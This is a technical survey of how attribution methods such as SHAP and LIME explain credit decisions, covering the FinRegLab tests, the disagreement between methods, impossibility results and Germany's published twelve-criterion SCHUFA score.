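On the complex models, the best tool had only 3 percent of neighbors accepted, and the worst of the four SHAP tools in this group had 6 percent. The worst LIME tool had 42 percent, which is worse than random choice. Accounting for the sign also mattered a great deal, since one of the SHAP tools that ignored it had 24 percent. Two of the three LIME tools ignored the sign as well, so the gap between SHAP and LIME in the table is partly due to careless ways of ranking features. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because the best LIME tool still had 20 percent.

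For the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the neighbor test, but LIME did better when the researchers changed the features. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME improved because its local straight-line approximation suits a simple model better. The choice between SHAP and LIME therefore matters most for the complex models, where lenders are also least able to spot a bad explanation by reading the model.

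### Why a true reason may change so little

For the best group of tools on the complex models, the model refused 96 percent of the neighbors who shared the four features, yet changing those features got only 13 percent of the refused applicants accepted.

Correlated features explain much of the difference. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a model that treats mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate features. Suppose a tool names only the 60-day feature. A neighbor with the same value will usually have similar values on the other two, and all three will count against that neighbor. The second test improves only the 60-day value, so most of the evidence of late payment remains.

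Other explanations are that each of the 652 features has only a small effect and that many of the 3,000 applicants were far from the approval line. A lender could have given some of them four accurate reasons even though no change to four features would have got them approved.

The two tests also rest on different definitions of a reason. Passing the neighbor test supports the claim that people with these characteristics generally get refused. A tool could pass it by naming a feature the model doesn't use, if that feature is closely correlated with ones the model does use. The second test would expose this, because changing an unused feature has no effect on the model's output. But the second test can undervalue a feature whose information also appears elsewhere in the file. The tests closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which can conflict, so it is reassuring that the same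 four SHAP tools did well on both tests for the complex models.

The researchers also tested whether the tools could tell an important feature from a similar one. They replaced each named feature with the feature most closely correlated with it and repeated the changes. For the complex models, the features named by the four successful SHAP tools always beat these substitutes, while those named by the LIME tools did so only 56 percent of the time. Beating a correlated substitute is stronger evidence than beating a random feature, because many random features hardly affect the estimate.

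Still, two of the successful tools agreed on average on only 1.8 of their four features. When the researchers grouped features by type of information, such as balances or severe late payments, agreement rose to 2.25. Features that two tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Much of the disagreement was therefore between related features, although most of it remained after grouping. Blattner and colleagues conclude that a named feature is best read as standing for itself and the features closely correlated with it.

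Neither test covered the letter that applicants receive. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of certain features, so the companies could not translate their four features into the phrases used in it. The models were also simpler to build than those lenders use. FinRegLab had no list of correct reasons to compare with the answers, so the tests can show that one tool's features mattered more than another's, but not that any tool found the four most important.

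### Reasons and routes to approval

Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies to find changes that could get each applicant approved within 12 months. The suggested changes led to approval for an average of 80 percent of applicants under the logistic regression, 36 percent under XGBoost, and 27 percent under the larger neural network.

One tool reached 98 percent with XGBoost, but no applicant could follow its advice. It proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant, and more than a quarter of them were larger than any one-year change in the researchers' data. The tools that kept to four changes mostly failed to get applicants approved by the complex models.

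The features in these plans also differed from the reasons for refusal. For the complex models, a company's plan and its reasons typically had one feature in common, and for more than a third of applicants they had none. This doesn't count against the reasons, but it means a lender can't assume that a tool that passed the first two tests will also give good advice.

### A later test with known risks

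The FinRegLab results date from 2023, and the report updates work first published in 2022. Real credit records could not settle whether the leading factors would change if the true risks replaced the trained model's estimates. Sudjianto and Burakov tested this in a simulation published in October 2026. The leading factor rarely changed, and the top two factors matched in 94 percent of positions.

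The simulation also reduces the concern that a model might behave erratically on the artificial records Shapley methods use, which combine the applicant's values with someone else's. Sudjianto and Burakov found typical errors of 0.24 to 0.27 in log-odds on these records, about the same as on the refused applicants' own records. The average gap that the attributions had to explain was much larger, at 1.48.

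This shows that a well-trained model's attributions can be close to those calculated from the real risks. But Sudjianto and Burakov used the same Shapley calculation and the same comparison applicants for both sets of attributions, so the similarity cannot show that either choice was right.

### How Upstart turns SHAP values into reasons

Upstart, a US company that uses AI models to make lending decisions, describes its method in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. It did not take part in the FinRegLab study, and it has a commercial interest in the claim that such models can produce good letters. It argues that AI models use more specific information than traditional models, so their letters can be more specific and give applicants a better chance of improving their position.

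Upstart computes a SHAP value for each feature and adds up the values within each "component", a group of similar features. One component might combine three measures of credit inquiries: the number in the last six months, the number of days in the last month with at least one, and the total on file. If that component is among those that raised the risk most, the letter can cite a high number of recent inquiries on the credit report.

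Adding the values up clearly helps when a model has many overlapping features. The inquiry features may together be a leading cause of a refusal, even though each receives too little credit to appear in a list of four. Blattner and colleagues also saw potential in grouping but did not test it. The sum of the features' values can differ from the group's own Shapley value, so Upstart's ranking of components may not match a ranking made by switching each component as a unit.

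Upstart also gives each applicant a "directionality score" that compares their data with a statement such as "balances too high". If the applicant's balances are low, the software can choose a different statement. This check goes further than US rules require. For the simulated applicant whose 24-year credit history counted against them, it would at least stop the lender from calling the history too short.

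A similar check deals with missing information. If an applicant never supplied details of their savings, the letter gives that as the reason instead of implying that the savings were too small, so the applicant can act on it immediately.

The FinRegLab tests support using SHAP values to find the features that most raised an applicant's risk, which is one step of this method. They don't cover the components, the direction check or the wording. They also don't support the claim that more specific reasons make approval more likely, and the small overlap between reasons and routes to approval gives some grounds for doubting it.

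### Zest AI's case against surrogate models

Zest AI, one of the seven companies in the FinRegLab study, sells lending models and explanation software. Its *Model Explainability* (2025) calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way to explain how ML models make decisions". Its main argument is about *surrogate* methods, such as LIME, which explain a simple stand-in for the model. Zest AI compares LIME to using straight lines to explain a curve, and says its own methods analyze the lender's actual model. For neural networks it uses Integrated Gradients, which takes the slopes directly from the model.

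Zest AI also rejects "drop-one" methods, which remove or change one input at a time and record the effect on the score, because it says they miss interactions between inputs. It disagrees with advocates of readable models too. It says they give up accuracy for a simplicity that is largely illusory, since lenders also use computers to produce reasons from simple models.

The distinction between a surrogate and the actual model is sound, and LIME's poor results on the complex models support it. But the two SHAP tools that ignored the sign also analyzed the actual model, and they did much worse than the other four. So direct access to the model is not enough, and the choice of reference still matters.

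Zest AI also overstates the study's findings when it says that no approach did better than the best Shapley-based one on either simple or complex models. The claim holds for the neighbor test, but in the logistic regression, changing the features named by the best LIME tool lowered the estimated risk by 19 points and got 32 percent of applicants accepted, compared with 17 points and 27 percent for the best SHAP tool. The researchers also kept the companies' individual results anonymous, so the study doesn't show whether Zest AI's own product was among the successful ones.

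Zest AI has since run its own test on a real lending model, with features grouped into reasons. The company replaces the inputs related to a reason in the letter with values from approved borrowers, then scores the applicant again. In its illustration, an applicant, Marie, has a 58 percent risk of default, and her main reason is "recent delinquencies." Her risk falls to 27 percent with those inputs replaced. Zest AI reports average score improvements of 15 to 53 percent across eight reasons.

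These improvements are evidence that the reasons mattered to the model. They would be stronger evidence if Zest AI had also reported what happens when it replaces inputs the letter did not name, because replacing a refused applicant's values with an approved borrower's will often improve the score, whichever inputs are replaced. The FinRegLab tests included such a comparison.

The second part of Zest AI's check is weaker. It recalculates the reasons after the replacement and passes if the original reason drops down the list. The original reason dropped by 5 to 16 places on average. But once Marie's delinquencies match those of approved borrowers, a Shapley calculation that compares her with approved borrowers will give the delinquencies little or no weight, whether or not they were a principal reason before.

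The check is also a drop-one test, applied to groups of inputs, so it will reject a genuine reason whenever a second problem alone would keep the applicant's risk high. Zest AI cites this kind of interaction to explain why it doesn't use drop-one methods to choose reasons, but it relies on a drop-one method for its own validation.

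## One applicant, several methods, different reasons

In the FinRegLab tests, two tools that both did well on average agreed on fewer than two of the four features behind a refusal. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

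When attribution methods disagree, it is usually because they measure different quantities, and people then draw conclusions that no attribution can support. Sometimes the methods do measure the same quantity. In that case at least one of them is wrong, and better software could correct it.

### How often methods disagree

The data scientists objected when two methods named different top features, ranked features differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against the same denial in another. The group didn't mind that the numbers differed in size, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares are on different scales.

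Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose one method lists late payments, credit use, inquiries and credit age, in that order, and another lists credit use, late payments, inquiries and balances. The lists share three of their four features, so their *feature agreement* is 0.75. Only inquiries are in the same position on both lists, so their *rank agreement* is 0.25. If one method shows inquiries raising the risk and the other shows them lowering it, the *signed rank agreement* is 0. The other measures count matching signs regardless of position, or compare the order of a chosen set of features.

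They applied these measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use the model's slopes. One of their datasets, German Credit, has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. Another has seven features for each of 4,937 US criminal defendants, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had rated as high or low risk. For a neural network trained to predict the COMPAS ratings, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, partly because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three.

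Disagreement was stronger on the German Credit data, perhaps because there are more ways to rank twenty features than seven. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regressions. On news articles, with single words as features, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position.

Sampling error explains little of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations of the tabular models stopped changing noticeably. For the COMPAS data, they computed the Shapley values exactly, using all 128 combinations of the seven features.

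The results for the slope-based methods better indicate why methods disagree. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. But the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients strongly disagreed. The gradient measures how sharply the output would respond to a small change in a feature, whereas Integrated Gradients measures how much the feature contributes to the gap between the applicant's output and the reference's. If an applicant's credit use is almost the same as the reference's, the output may respond sharply to a small change in credit use even though credit use accounts for almost none of the gap.

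Disagreement doesn't even require two methods. In Sudjianto and Burakov's credit simulation, a new comparison group was often enough to change the leading factor.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the feature's value in 7 percent. Their most common reasons were that a method was newer or had a better theory behind it (33 percent) and that its explanation matched their intuition (32 percent).

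Intuition is a poor guide when explanations disagree. If a model relies on something absurd, a correct explanation will look absurd, and a practitioner who prefers a more sensible-looking one will miss the fault. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two suggested a measure of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues proved that these measures can conflict too, so those two would still have had to choose one.

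Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a provider who has to explain a decision could also exploit the disagreement between methods to give almost any explanation it likes. US lenders are free to pick their method, so a lender could try several and send the applicant the most convenient reasons.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree more about it. The paper leaves open which explanations are right. Greater agreement would make it harder for a lender to pick the method that gives the reasons it prefers, but two methods can agree on a reason that misleads the applicant.

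### What an attribution cannot reveal about a small change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that inferring from a large positive attribution that lowering the feature would lower the risk can be no better than guessing. Many people make this inference.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose an applicant owes $20,000 and has a risk score of 50, while the reference person owes $5,000 and has a score of 20. Debt is the only feature, so it gets all 30 points. The applicant wants to know whether paying off $1,000 would help. Three different models could have produced the same attribution:

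| | Risk at $5,000 | Risk at $19,000 | Risk at $20,000 | Attribution to debt | Effect of paying off $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 48 | 50 | 30 | −2 |
| Model 2 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 20 | 52 | 50 | 30 | +2 |

The attribution depends only on the risks at $5,000 and $20,000, so it carries no information about what happens at $19,000.

The theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. If a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model.

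The proof needs two further assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously, and the reference data must include values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to combine any behavior within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now suppose that someone uses the attributions to decide whether the model has a certain behavior near the applicant, such as a risk that falls when debt falls. *Sensitivity* is how often their rule detects the behavior when it is present, and *specificity* is how often the rule correctly reports that it is absent, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. For any rule that uses only the attributions,

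$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, because its sensitivity and specificity are both one half. The proof shows that for any behavior near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both that behavior and that attribution. As in the table, the model's curve only has to bend in the right way away from the applicant.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for the models that lenders train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. For changes of up to 10 percent of a feature's range, they tested whether attributions showed which way to change the feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular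 data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though they failed in other cases.

In the FinRegLab tests, by contrast, SHAP clearly beat LIME on the complex models, but those tests involved larger changes or comparisons with other applicants. LIME and gradients describe how the model behaves for inputs close to the applicant's, so it makes sense that they do best on questions about small changes.

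Users have several ways around the theorem. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and most methods are reliable if the model is linear. If the applicant knows that the lender built its model so that more debt never lowers the risk, as Wells Fargo did for several features, they can also rule out Model 3. But Models 1 and 2 both satisfy that constraint, so the applicant still doesn't know whether paying off $1,000 would make any difference.

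The simplest solution is to run the model again with a debt of $19,000. Answering broader questions takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would usually be enough to find out whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features, provided that its output can't change too steeply. That is a small computing job for a lender, but an applicant who has only the letter can't run the model.

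In all three models, debt accounts for 30 points of the gap between the applicant and the reference, and the theorem doesn't affect that claim.

### A large share for a feature that could not have mattered

Exact Shapley values can also give a misleading ranking of the features behind a decision. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example with four features, here called A, B, C and D, each either 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if D is 1 and exactly two of A, B and C are 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. In the case to be explained, all four features are 1, so the output is 0.

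Changing A, B or C alone would make the output 1, but changing D alone would have no effect, because the output is 0 whenever A, B and C are all 1. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature like D *irrelevant* to the decision because it doesn't appear in any minimal set of features that guarantees the decision, or in any minimal set of changes that reverses it.

To compute the Shapley values, they take the average output over all 16 possible combinations as the reference, which is 3/16. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, in random order, and treating 0 and 1 as equally likely for each feature that is still hidden. The effect of revealing D depends on how many of the others are already known:

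| Known features among A, B and C | Average output before revealing D | Average output after revealing D | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is equally likely, so D's Shapley value is the average of the four changes, about 0.172. The four features' Shapley values must add up to −3/16, the difference between the output of 0 and the average output. A, B and C are interchangeable, so each gets about −0.120. D therefore has the largest value, even though it could not have mattered.

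D's value comes from the first three rows, where A, B and C might not all be 1. D raises the expected output in those situations, but the applicant was not in any of them.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 62 percent of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger attribution than a relevant one in at least one case. This figure overstates how common the problem is, because each function has 16 cases. There were about 105,000 such problems in more than a million cases, and an irrelevant feature had the largest attribution in fewer than 2 cases in 1,000. Most of these functions are also unlike anything a lender would use. But Huang and Marques-Silva prove that examples like theirs exist for any number of features from four upward, so having more features doesn't rule the problem out.

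Lenders commonly name only the factors that count against an applicant, which would avoid this mistake. If 0 means refusal, D's positive value counts in the applicant's favor, so the lender would omit it. Using an approved person as the reference would also avoid the mistake. The output is 1 only if D is 1, so any approved person has the same D as the applicant, and D's attribution is zero. But neither remedy works for every function. Marques-Silva and Huang found that in 12 percent of functions an irrelevant feature could outrank a relevant one with the same sign.

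They concluded that the whole idea of explaining models with Shapley values was "fundamentally flawed". A year later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) reached a narrower conclusion. They attribute the problem to the function $v$, which gives the value of each set of known features, and keep Shapley's rule for dividing the total. Their main alternative sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, only sets that contain A, B and C guarantee the output of 0, so these three features get one third each and D gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this $v$ a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

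The new values have drawbacks. Computing them is NP-hard even for some kinds of model whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. This means that no known method is fast in every case. If the output is a number, someone has to decide how large a change matters. A guarantee must hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that no real applicant has.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a fix that needs less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP software on a simpler output that records only whether the decision stays the same. In 112 cases from six small decision trees, the usual SHAP values ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. The researchers have no proof that the fix always works.

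### Features that correct other features

In the Boolean example, D had no influence on one decision. A feature can also influence every decision and still carry no information about who will repay. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable* if it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

Suppose holiday spending raises everyone's card balance by $1,000 in December, and this increase doesn't affect the risk of default. The month in which the credit bureau recorded the balance is then also unrelated to default. But a good model will use the month, because a $4,000 balance in December reflects the same underlying debt as a $3,000 balance in June. Suppose the model adds 10 risk points for each $1,000 of recorded balance and subtracts 10 points if the balance was recorded in December.

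An applicant with a June balance of $5,000 scores 50. An approved reference person with a December balance of $4,000 scores 30. The balance and the month each account for 10 points of the 20-point gap. A letter based on these attributions would list the balance and the month of the record as equally important main reasons, and the applicant might well conclude that the lender considers people with June records a bad risk.

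Haufe and colleagues show that suppressors can receive very large weights. In one example, two features contain correlated noise, and only the first is related to the outcome. If the noise has a correlation of 0.8 and is three times as large in the first feature as in the second, the best linear model gives the second feature 2.4 times as much weight as the first, with the opposite sign. They list SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give importance to suppressors.

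A readable model has the same problem. If the model in the December example were a points table, the table would have a line for the month. Tests that change a feature and observe the output won't expose the suppressor either, because the model does use it.

In this sense the attribution is correct, because the US commentary requires factors that the system actually scored, and this system scored the month. But it would be a mistake to infer that the month predicts default, or that a different month would make the applicant more likely to repay. A sensible lender would treat the balance and the month as one factor, the seasonally adjusted balance, which would account for all 20 points.

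It is unclear how often this happens in lending. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to dismiss suppressors in artificial data designed to contain them, but says the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Features that carry the same information

Correlation between features can produce suppressors, but duplicated information causes a different difficulty. Suppose two credit bureaus hold identical records of late payments, half of all applicants have paid late, and a model uses only the first bureau's record. The model gives late payers a risk of 40 and everyone else 0, so the average is 20 and a late payer is 20 points above it.

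If the method varies each record independently, the first bureau's record gets all 20 points. If it averages over similar people, as some versions of SHAP do, each record gets 10, because either one alone shows that the applicant has paid late.

The independent approach reflects what the model uses, but it can, oddly, give different attributions for two models that score every real applicant the same. A second model could take half of its points from each bureau's record. Because the records always match, its scores would equal the first model's, yet each record would now get 10 points. The two models would give different scores only if an applicant's records conflicted, which never happens.

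US law settles part of this choice, because a lender can't give the second bureau's record as a reason if the model ignores it. Grouping the records settles more of it, because both would appear in the letter as "late payments". Grouping works less well for features that are correlated but mean different things to an applicant. If a lender combined income and debt into one factor, the applicant wouldn't know which was the problem.

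Haufe and colleagues think that such confusion will continue as long as researchers design a method first and look for uses afterward. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it ought to highlight, so there is no standard for judging its answers wrong. Haufe and colleagues want developers to find out what the recipients need to know and state it as a formal problem before they design a method, analyze it mathematically and test it on data for which the right answer is known.

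Pattern, a method that meets a stated standard, relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the paper's examples, it correctly gives suppressors no importance. But it would be unsuitable for a US refusal letter, because it can give importance to a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with the output. A method suited to finding out what predicts default may therefore be unsuitable for explaining what a lender's model did.

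### What better engineering can fix

Shanklin and colleagues, writing about tests of faithfulness, distinguish errors in measuring a fixed target from choices that the requirement leaves open. This distinction is also useful for attribution methods.

*Estimation error* is the part that engineers can remove. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so two runs can produce different reasons for the same applicant. Taking more samples reduces the difference, and a lender that sorts its features into a handful of groups can remove it by computing the Shapley values exactly. Some other faults, such as ignoring the sign of an attribution, are just as easy to fix.

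More computing power would not settle which method to use, which reference to compare the applicant with, or how to treat correlated features. In the first section's income and debt example, the leading reason changed with the reference even though both calculations were exact. Someone has to make these choices and justify them by what the explanation is for. Engineers can help by showing how much the reasons depend on them. A lender could fix its method before it sees any results, apply it to every applicant, and record how often another defensible choice would have changed the leading reason. If the leading reason would have changed in one letter in three, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the lender should be reluctant to present it as *the* reason.

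Other problems come from claims that attributions cannot support, even when the attributions are made more accurate. A lender that wants to tell applicants whether a change would get them approved should run the model with that change. It needs repayment records to check whether a feature predicts default, and it generally needs causal evidence from outside the model to check whether changing that feature would make someone more likely to repay.

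Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex because it exploits that information or because it is removing the effect of sex from another feature, and the attribution alone doesn't show which. A low attribution to sex doesn't prove that the model is fair either. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite studies in which researchers deliberately built discriminatory models that SHAP and LIME made look fair. They conclude that explanations computed after the fact cannot certify that a model reasons about different groups in the same way.

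## A credit score that people can add up themselves

Explanations computed after the fact depend on the method chosen, and nobody outside the lender can check them against the model. A company can avoid both problems by using a readable model and publishing it. Germany's dominant credit bureau, SCHUFA, did this on March 17, 2026. It is a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people, as Huertas notes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

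The new score is the sum of the points a person earns on twelve criteria, and it ranges from 100 to 999. The old method used about 250 data points according to *The new SCHUFA score*, a guide from BBVA, a bank that has adopted the new score, or around 100 criteria according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026). People can see their stored data free of charge in an online account, where SCHUFA also provides an explanation tool so that they can calculate the score themselves.

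### Working out a score

SCHUFA publishes the points for each criterion, and Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, collects the ranges in one table. Take an invented 22-year-old, Lena, who opened her first current account with an overdraft at 18 and moved to a new apartment three months ago:

| Criterion | Possible points | Lena's record | Lena's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
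| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Four years | 23 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Three months | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Account and card inquiries, past year | 0–117 | None | 117 |
| Other inquiries, past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Installment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an installment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
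| Status of installment loans | 0–19 | Never had one | 9 |
| Property loan or guarantee | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Reported | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 709 |

Expatica, a website for foreigners living in Germany, lists the bands: 776 and above is "outstanding", 709 to 775 is "good", 642 to 708 is "acceptable" and anything lower is "sufficient". Lena's score of 709 is the lowest in the "good" band.

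She can also work out how getting a credit card would change her score. One inquiry for an account or card cuts that line from 117 points to 82. Having no card earns 24 points, because there is no credit risk, but SCHUFA gives nothing for a card in its first six months. Lena would lose 59 points in total and drop to 650, which is only "acceptable". After a year the card would earn 23 points, still one fewer than having no card. She could not have learned any of this from a list of SHAP values, because it would have covered only her present record.

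Even here, the main reason for Lena's score depends on what it is compared with. Compared with a perfect score, she loses most from her recent move (94 points). Her roommate moved in on the same day and differs from her in only two ways: a ten-year-old bank contract, worth 49 points, and no inquiries from shops or phone companies, worth 99. Compared with the roommate, Lena loses 28 points for inquiries, 26 for the age of her bank contract and none for the move. But because the points add up, she can make any comparison she likes without having to divide joint effects between features.

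The table can also split one cause across several lines. If Lena took out a seven-year car loan, she would lose 61 points for its remaining term and 9 for its status, plus some of the 66 points she gets for having taken out no loan in the past year. Someone who looked only at the largest single loss could underestimate how much the loan mattered.

The effect of an inquiry from a debt collector is harder to calculate. SCHUFA warns that such an inquiry lowers the score for twelve months, but its page on payment defaults doesn't give the number of points.

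### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave the best-known argument for models of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin first argues that a separate explanation of a black box can't be entirely faithful. If it reproduced everything the model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right for 90 percent of cases is wrong for the rest, and the person reading it can't tell whether it is right for theirs.

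This objection is strong against surrogates such as LIME but weaker against exact Shapley values, which can be correct for every applicant. Exact Shapley values leave out so much, though, that an applicant can't use them to recalculate the score.

Rudin also argues that lenders and courts usually lose little or no accuracy by choosing a readable model, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of late payments. In one of Rudin's examples, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offenses predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, the commercial tool that rates criminal defendants. A general reason to expect such results is that, for many datasets, a large number of models are about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

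The credit evidence in the FinRegLab study is less favorable. Out of 100 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, its logistic regression ranked 18 the wrong way round, while its XGBoost model misranked 13, more than a quarter fewer. That difference is substantial for a lender with hundreds of thousands of applicants.

But the complex model also had many more features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the model's form. Logistic regression is a fairly weak example of a readable model. A readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature can capture patterns that a straight line misses, and might have closed part of the gap. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same data and work hard on the readable one.

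Rudin's proposed rule would forbid a black box in high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker version seems easy to defend however large the accuracy gap is, because without that figure neither applicants nor regulators can judge how much accuracy they gain by accepting a model they can't read.

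SCHUFA's change would make a good test. The new score replaces six scores for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, retail and mail order. Analysts could apply the old and new methods to the same people and compare the predictions with later defaults in each industry. Using one score for every purpose may reduce accuracy even if twelve criteria are enough for any single purpose.

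### Keeping a complex model's reasons sensible

Some companies prefer the compromise that Wells Fargo used, in which the model stays complex but certain features can affect the risk in only one direction. This is a *monotonic constraint*. If $f$ is the estimated risk, $x_i$ the number of late payments and $x_{-i}$ the rest of the applicant's record, the constraint requires that

$$x_i\le x_i' \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x_i,x_{-i})\le f(x_i',x_{-i})$$

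for every possible $x_{-i}$. In words, more late payments never lower the risk when everything else stays the same. Programs that build decision trees can enforce this by rejecting any split that would break the rule and limiting the values further down the tree. In a neural network, developers can restrict the signs of the weights.

Without the constraint, a model can learn chance patterns in its data. If only a few people in the training data had five late payments, and most of them happened to repay, the model may treat five late payments as less risky than four. If the lender then compares an applicant who has four late payments with an approved borrower who has five, late payments will count against the applicant because the applicant has too few of them.

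The constraint rules this out. If the applicant has fewer late payments than the reference, switching from the reference's number to the applicant's can't raise the risk, whatever order the features are switched in. The baseline Shapley value for late payments therefore can't be positive.

In 2021 Equifax, a large US credit bureau, compared constrained and unconstrained models and found that only the unconstrained ones gave consumers nonsensical explanations. Equifax has a commercial interest in that result, because it sells a constrained neural network called NeuroDecision. The argument about Shapley values doesn't depend on trusting Equifax, though, and the constraints didn't reduce the accuracy of the Wells Fargo network. That network's customers were simulated, so the effect on real data could be different.

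A constraint also requires someone to decide in advance which direction is sensible, which isn't always obvious. A property loan is a large debt, yet SCHUFA awards 55 points for having one. It says that people with such loans default less often because banks check them thoroughly and they usually have stable finances. A developer who constrained the model to always treat more debt as more risk would have excluded this pattern. Applicants also still can't read a constrained network, so they can't recalculate their scores as Lena can.

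### Why these criteria?

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), draws on complaints that people brought to consumer advice centers between March and May 2026. It describes striking individual cases, so it doesn't show how common the problems are. Many of the complaints are about criteria that people understood. One person asked, "What does my apartment have to do with my finances?" Others objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper bank account, or for credit checks that companies run without giving the customer a say.

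SCHUFA's answer is mostly statistical. It says that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties, and that people with many recent inquiries default more often. It has also reduced the weight of inquiries from 40 percent in the old bank score to about 20 percent. This fits the table, where the two inquiry lines make up 216 of the 999 points.

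These associations may well be real, but they don't show that it is fair to lower someone's score for moving when they moved for work and have never missed a payment. The published points let people see that their score is lower because of how a group behaves, but not whether that is justified.

Age raises the same difficulty. SCHUFA doesn't use age as a criterion, but Lena is too young to have a twenty-year-old bank contract or a fifteen-year-old credit card. One 22-year-old complained to an advice center that the score treated normal circumstances at that age as risks. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated good or outstanding. A consumer advice center quoted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge* thinks the charge of unfairness to the young is only partly right. SCHUFA's figure shows that most young people can get a good score, but we would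 need default rates by age to tell whether those who fall short are riskier than older people with the same score.

Another complaint came from a man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, who scored 695. The table shows why, since none of the twelve criteria covers savings or income. He disputes the decision to measure creditworthiness without them.

vzbv points out that data protection rules may prevent a bureau from using contract data indefinitely after a contract ends. A customer who closes a twenty-year-old account could therefore fall from 69 points to 0 on that line if their only other contract is new. SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

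### Whether the record is right

Errors do occur. Jäger mentions confused identities, reports that companies should never have made, and paid debts that still appear as open. If SCHUFA wrongly recorded a recently settled default for Lena, she would get 100 points instead of 264, and her score would fall from 709 to 545. If it recorded the default as still open, she would have no score at all, and companies would learn only that she had an unpaid debt.

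The points table helps a person contest such an entry by showing where to look and how many points it affects, but the person has to get the evidence elsewhere. For instance, the creditor is responsible for reporting that a debt has been settled, so if that note is missing, the customer may need to get the creditor to report it.

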